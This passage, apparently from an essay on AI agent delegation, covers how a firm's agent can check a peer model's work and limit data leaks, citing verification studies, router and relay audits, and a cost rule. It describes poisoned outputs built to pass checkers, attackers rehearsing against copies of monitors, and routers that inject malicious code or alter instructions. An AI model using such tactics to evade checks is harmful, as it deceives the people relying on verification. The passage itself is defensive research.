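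The delegator should at least avoid asking a model to check its own work. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Changing the evidence should help more with the lawsuit summary, because three models that read the same incomplete court page all rely on one piece of evidence. The firm's agent could look up the target's former names in a company register and search the court records for each of them. It could also compare the total claims in the summary with the amount set aside for lawsuits in the target's accounts. A peer that searched only under the current name would have no influence on either source.

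The case for this so far rests mostly on reasoning, not tests. Han recommends new evidence sources but doesn't test any. Manrique and colleagues call grounding answers in legal sources promising, but the models they tested had no such sources. They cite earlier studies of US law, in which general models such as GPT-4 gave false information on more than half of queries, while commercial tools that retrieve documents were wrong 17% to 33% of the time. Those studies used different questions and older models. Even if retrieval reduces errors, that doesn't show whether other checkers would catch the ones that remain.

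Measurements support checking code by running it. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, Liu ran each model's program on the same inputs and compared the outputs. When all the outputs matched, the programs passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when their outputs differed.

But a test can miss the same faults the programmer missed, particularly if the same model writes the code and the tests. Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that passed 200 tests each and still contained the same faults. Automatic checkers can also repeat their own errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined a program that grades maths answers by fixed rules. When one model answered the same question eight times, the grader's errors on those answers had a correlation of 0.530, so by Kohli's formula the eight were equivalent to about 1.7 independent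 ones. Xin notes that some of this correlation may reflect how hard each question was.

Random tests are weak protection against a planted fault. The worst student program failed on nearly 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests. If a malicious programmer plants a fault that only one input in a million triggers, the program has a 99.98% chance of passing the same number of tests.

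### An experiment with deliberate lies

Laws and colleagues measured how well one auditor catches deliberate lies, but testing one auditor can't show whether several would miss the same lies. To find out, researchers could start with a few hundred companies for which lawyers have listed every lawsuit. For each company, they would collect a correct summary, an honest but wrong one from an ordinary peer, and a poisoned one from an attacker who is rewarded only if the delegator accepts it. The two wrong summaries should contain errors of similar importance, such as each omitting one lawsuit of about the same size.

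Some attackers would know nothing about the checks, some would know which models the delegator uses, and some could also test their attacks on copies of those models. Every summary would go through the same four sets of checks: one model repeated, several models from one family, models from different families, and checks that use different evidence. A parallel trial with code could add executable tests. The correct summaries would show how often each set rejects good work.

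For each set, the researchers would compare the share of poisoned summaries that pass every check with the share expected from the individual false-accept rates if the checkers' mistakes were independent. They would need many attacks, because even if none of 300 poisoned summaries passed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To look for blind spots, they would also need around 50 verdicts from each checker on at least some of the summaries.

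If rehearsal greatly raised the pass rate for panels of different models but not for checks with different evidence, the firm should spend its money on new sources instead of more models. If it greatly raised both pass rates, neither kind of variety would reliably defend against a peer that knows the checks. The firm would then have to keep some checks secret or do the lawsuit search itself.

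## Can results be checked without exposing the data to more peers?

A delegator that wants different kinds of checkers will often have to use some that other people own, and each of those must see at least part of the payload. If three research companies do the lawsuit search, all three learn the target's name.

If each peer leaks what it receives with probability ℓ, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak from *n* peers is

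1 − (1 − ℓ)ⁿ.

If ℓ is 5%, the chance of a leak is 5% with one peer and 14.3% with three. In the earlier voting example, three peers cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, so the firm gets about a quarter as many wrong answers but almost three times the risk of a leak. With BOINC's method, which often needs only two peers, the chance of a leak is 10.6%.

These figures assume that errors and leaks are independent. Peers that run the same model on the same company's servers might leak together, which would keep the chance of a leak closer to 5%, but they would also make many of the same mistakes. Choosing very different peers makes voting more reliable but raises the chance that at least one of them leaks the data.

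Giving the checkers less information reduces the risk, but may leave them unable to judge the answer. A checker that doesn't know the target's name can't tell whether the answer omits a lawsuit. Tomašev and colleagues note that the best performance often requires full context. Seeam and colleagues warn that removing too much information can make a subtask unsolvable, and the same presumably applies to checks.

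### Why replication doesn't protect secrets

This conflict long predates AI agents. Byzantine fault tolerance (BFT) keeps a service correct even when some of its machines fail or return false results. The usual design needs 3*f* + 1 copies of the service to withstand *f* faulty ones. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that this copying hurts confidentiality. With four copies, three correct machines can outvote a faulty one, but the faulty one still has all the data.

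*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about systems that govern AI agents. BFT can protect these systems against wrong answers and outages but not against leaks, because it controls how the machines agree and doesn't limit which data they can read.

Yin and colleagues' remedy includes a filter between the machines that do the work and the outside world. The firm could build such a filter around its own servers, but not around a stranger's machines. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (2016) describes dividing a secret key among the machines so that the pieces held by any group of up to *f* of them reveal nothing about it. Like the secret splitting that Xu and colleagues propose, this works for keys but not for a lawsuit search.

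### How often do strangers leak?

The 5% is an assumption. The nearest measurements are of routers, services that pass an agent's requests to a model provider and can read everything in them. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. Seventeen (4%) touched Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and nine (2%) injected malicious code.

Most of these routers were free and came from public communities, so a licensed research company may well be safer. But the 4% includes only routers that touched the bait, and a router that just kept a copy of the payload would leave no sign. Short tests can also miss bad behaviour. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes a router that began changing instructions only after 50 requests.

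In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 similar services, called relays, and found no confirmed cases of injected content in 3,332 responses. They state that their tests can't show whether a relay stores conversations, because a relay can store them and still return correct answers. A delegator can therefore estimate a peer's error rate from its answers, but not its leak rate.

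### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

The delegator can avoid any extra exposure by checking the result on its own machine. This is difficult because its own model is usually the weaker one, which is why it sent the work out.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. Each checker read the problem and the proposed solution, reasoned in writing, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, but a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it, so its wrong solution looks plausible.

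Using a stronger peer may therefore reduce accepted errors by less than it reduces errors overall. Suppose a weak peer is wrong 30% of the time and a strong one 10%. At the measured false-accept rates, the delegator would accept a wrong answer on 9.6% of tasks from the weak peer and 8.3% from the strong one. The strong peer would still save time, because the delegator would redo fewer rejected tasks.

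A bigger checker doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough for a good laptop. On answers from strong models, and on very easy or very hard problems, the two gave similar benefits because neither helped much. Discarding the answers they rejected raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also clearly better at checking.

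This is partly because the checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39.1% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, the checker's own solution contained a mistake. These models are now old, but the delegator's local model will usually still be weaker than the remote one.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a check that needs less computation. A second model processes the question and the finished answer once, without generating any text, and software measures how unlikely each token of the answer is under that model. In their example, Llama-3-8B generates the answer that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags the mistake.

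Their main score is

CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)),

where *x* is the question, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the answer's *T* tokens, and *p* is the probability the checker gives each token after reading everything before it. A score of 1 means the checker was certain of every token in advance. A score of 10 means that, on average, it was as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

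Gorbett and Jana measure success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, CMP averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the answering model's own uncertainty. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. AUROC reached 0.90 when the checker solved the GSM8K problems itself and compared final answers, but a delegator whose own model can solve a problem has little reason to send it out.

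In every pair, the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so these results don't show that a weaker model can check a stronger one. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that they did not directly test that case. CMP failed on one pair of nearly equal models, Qwen-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The models' accuracy differed by one percentage point, and CMP's AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal weakens as the checker's advantage shrinks or reverses.

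That is only one pair, and the MMLU results are more encouraging. CMP worked about as well there when the checker was 6 points more accurate as when it was 47 points more accurate. Gorbett and Jana conclude that, on such questions, differences in training matter more than differences in ability. But in one of their best pairs of similar-sized models, OLMo-7B scored 56% while its checker, Qwen-7B, scored 72%. On TriviaQA, the checker's advantage did matter, with an average AUROC of 0.78 for pairs with large gaps and 0.59 for pairs with small ones.

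CMP would also be a poor check on the lawsuit summary. A local model would assign a low probability to any unfamiliar case number, whether real or invented. If the peer left out a lawsuit, the summary would contain no tokens about it to score.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A weak checker is more likely to succeed when it doesn't need to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues give the example of convex optimization, which includes problems such as finding the cheapest way to ship goods between warehouses. A solver can return a plan along with a certificate, a second set of numbers that proves no plan can cost less than a given amount. If the plan costs exactly that amount, it is the cheapest possible, and the checker needs only some arithmetic to confirm this.

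The date parser is similar because the firm can run the returned code on its own contracts, however weak its model is. For the lawsuit summary, even a small model can check an expiry date against the filing, but finding omissions still takes another search.

A laptop can also check that a remote machine ran the right model. With *Maverick* (2026), the client sends the model's large matrix calculations to the remote machine and checks the results itself. A laptop and a desktop generated text with Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster this way than by running the whole model locally. With the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second.

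No second peer sees the data, but those speeds are for verification alone, which doesn't hide the input from the remote machine. *Maverick* also has a private mode, which it reports is 10 to 12 times as fast as another private system when run in a data centre with some of the work done in advance.

### Sending outside checkers only one claim

If the firm can't check something itself, it can send an outside checker one statement instead of the whole summary. For example, it could send a clause with the names removed and ask whether a claim made under it in June 2025 would expire in 2025 or 2027. The checker can answer that without knowing who is involved.

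The risk grows with the number of questions, as in the earlier example of pension rules, import duties and warehouse leases. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and demonstrates it in scenarios where an attacker must combine several agents' answers to infer something sensitive. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, controls that examine one step at a time are weakest against this kind of leak.

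Limiting each message separately is not enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a rule of the form

*I*(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ,

which means that the output *O*ᵢ of agent *i* may reveal at most εᵢ about that agent's secret *S*ᵢ. Even if every agent obeys its own limit, the whole chain can reveal much more, because later agents reuse and combine what earlier ones wrote. The firm would need a running total, similar to PlanTwin's disclosure budget, for each checker and for any checkers that might share an owner.

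Some evidence suggests that a local model can get useful help while revealing less private data. In *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?*, Hartmann, Tran and colleagues (2024) gave a local model ways to limit the private data in its requests to a remote one. On several datasets, the local model did better with this help than alone, but they tested help with answering questions, not with checking answers. Zhou and colleagues, like Gorbett and Jana, gave their checkers the whole question, so neither group's results show how much worse a checker does when the delegator hides part of it.

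### Replicating harmless payloads and dividing secret ones

The firm could also use replicas only for payloads that contain no secrets, such as the stripped date function, where a 14.3% chance of a leak hardly matters. This requires more computation, and if the firm has missed a secret in the code, every replica exposes it again.

If the secret lies in a combination of facts, the delegator can divide them among peers. Suppose two peers each hold half of what someone would need to identify the target. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that both halves get out is 0.25%. The delegator could also give each half to two peers and compare their answers. The secret would then get out only if at least one peer in each pair leaked, which has a probability of (1 − 0.95²)², or about 1%. That is lower than the 5% risk of sending everything to one peer, even though four peers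 are involved.

These figures depend on the peers not colluding. If one company secretly owns them all, the chance of a leak rises back to at least 5%. Dividing the facts also doesn't help with the lawsuit search, which needs the target's full name.

The firm could use multi-party computation instead, but it is slow. *PermLLM* (2024) takes three seconds to produce each token with a 6-billion-parameter model, so a 500-token summary would take 25 minutes. That speed depends on shuffling some of the numbers, and *PermLLM* acknowledges that this relies on a non-standard security assumption.

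A less resource-intensive approach keeps the first and last layers of the model on the delegator's machine and sends only the middle layers out. The remote machine receives intermediate numbers instead of text, but *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) studies how that machine could use them to reconstruct both the prompt and the response, even if the remote party follows the protocol and colludes with nobody.

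### When is it worth delegating?

The delegator can compare all these risks with the cost of doing the work itself. It should delegate only if

*R* + *K* + *wW* + ℓ*L* < *H*.

*R* is the cost of the remote work, including finding a peer and agreeing terms, and *K* is the cost of checking. After checking, the delegator accepts a wrong result with probability *w* and then loses *W*. A leak occurs with probability ℓ and causes a loss of *L*. *H* is the cost of local work. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "complexity floor" for the point below which *R* and *K* alone rule out delegating.

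The table applies the rule to the firm's two subtasks, scoring each drawback in invented units. Local work scores 10 in every row, and a wrong parser or lawsuit summary scores 50. A leak scores 10 for the parser but 1,000 for the lawsuit summary, because it would reveal the target's name.

| Subtask and assumed rates | Remote work | Checking | Wrong result | Leak | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
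| Parser: 2% wrong, 5% leak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Send |
| Parser: 15% wrong, 5% leak | 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 11 | Keep |
| Lawsuits: 10% wrong, 5% leak | 2 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 61 | Keep |
| Lawsuits: 10% wrong, no leak | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 11 | Keep |
| Lawsuits: 2% wrong, 0.2% leak | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Send |

With 2% of results wrong, the parser is worth sending until the leak rate reaches 60%, so the firm doesn't need to know that rate precisely. The decision is more sensitive to errors, and the firm should keep the parser if the share of wrong results it accepts rises above 13%. The size of the loss also matters. If a planted fault in the parser could cost 1,000 instead of 50, a 2% chance of accepting one would raise the total to 23.5.

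The lawsuit search needs both a lower leak rate and better checking before the firm should send it to a peer. The total is 11 even if the peer never leaks, and better checking isn't enough while the leak rate stays at 5%. If the firm accepts wrong summaries 2% of the time, it should send the search only when the leak rate is below 0.3%. An enclave might lower the rate that far, but nobody has measured whether it would.

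Replicas would cost more than they save in both cases. Using three peers for the lawsuit search would reduce the expected loss due to errors from 5 to 1.4 but raise the expected loss due to leaks from 50 to about 143. For the parser, the total cost would rise from 4.5 to about 8.5, mostly because the firm would pay for the work three times.

The rule is misleading if *H* leaves out the firm's own mistakes. With a loss of 50, including them doesn't change the decision about the lawsuits. Even if the firm's own search were certain to fail, keeping it would cost 10 + 50 = 60, which is still less than the 61 for sending it. But missing a lawsuit that should have stopped the purchase could cost as much as a leak. Suppose both cost 1,000, the leak rate is still 5%, and the firm would accept a wrong summary 10% of the time from the peer and 30% of the time from its own model. Sending the search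 would then cost 2 + 4 + 100 + 50 = 156 and keeping it would cost 10 + 300 = 310, so the firm should send it.

### What would settle the choice

The firm can measure its rate of accepted errors fairly directly. It could send the peer some companies whose lawsuits its lawyers already know, check the summaries as usual, and count the wrong ones it accepts. It could repeat the check with the names hidden, and again with one claim at a time, to see how much accuracy the checker loses with less context. It could then have an attacker model try to guess the company from what the checker saw in each version.

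Researchers could also test weaker checkers by reversing Gorbett and Jana's pairs, for instance by having Qwen-0.5B check Qwen-7B. This would be easy because all the models in those pairs are small enough to run on modest hardware.

Any measured rate can go out of date. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days. In seven combinations, the relay's answers had started or stopped differing noticeably from the official model's.

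Leak rates are much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, the firm would need about 1,000 trials without a leak. Each trial would need bait that reveals when someone uses it, such as a planted password or an email address given to only one peer. An invented acquisition target would be poor bait because nobody could buy its shares. The trials would also detect only leaks that someone acted on where the firm could see it, so the firm would still have to guess how often peers keep a real target's name and sell it quietly.
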